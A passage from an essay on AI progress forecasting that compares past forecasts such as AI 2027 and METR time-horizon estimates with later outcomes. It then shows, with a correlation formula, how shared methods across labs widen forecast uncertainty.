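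Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back at reasons to expect an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of under four hours, even on METR's newer tasks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he was too cautious a year later, when he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

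Progress was also slower at first than *AI 2027* forecast, by its authors' reckoning. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February they graded progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Todd cites a later assessment that put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues say that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

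Todd notes that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Although somewhat too fast, the scenario has tracked events better than most of the careful forecasts. That is some evidence for paying attention to aggressive forecasts over the next year or two, but 18 months without a plateau can't show who will be right about one.

### Why shared methods may widen the range

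The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. Shared methods are a reason to take both a slowdown or plateau and a sharp acceleration seriously, but this argument rests on how the field is organised, and nobody has measured the effect.

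If every lab uses nearly the same methods and those methods stop improving, all the labs stall at about the same time. If one lab finds an improvement, the others can adopt it within months, as they did with reasoning training. If labs used unrelated methods, one lab's unexpected setbacks would be partly offset by another's unexpected advances.

A simple formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose n labs are equally uncertain about their own speed of progress, with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two labs is ρ. The standard deviation of the average speed is then

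s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For five labs with unrelated methods (ρ = 0), this is 0.45 s. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.92 s, about twice as much.

The effect can be larger on forecasts of when the first lab will reach a milestone. Suppose each of five labs has a 40% chance of reaching the work-year horizon by the end of 2029. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets there is 92%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 40%. A forecaster who treats five well-funded labs as five separate attempts will therefore be too confident that at least one will succeed.

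Sharing methods may also have raised each lab's chance of success, so it doesn't necessarily make a late date more likely overall. Even with different architectures, the labs would not be independent, because they buy chips from the same few suppliers and compete for the same investors. A long stall would push money and researchers towards alternatives, which could end the stall sooner. How much sooner would depend on whether anyone had already developed an alternative far enough to use.
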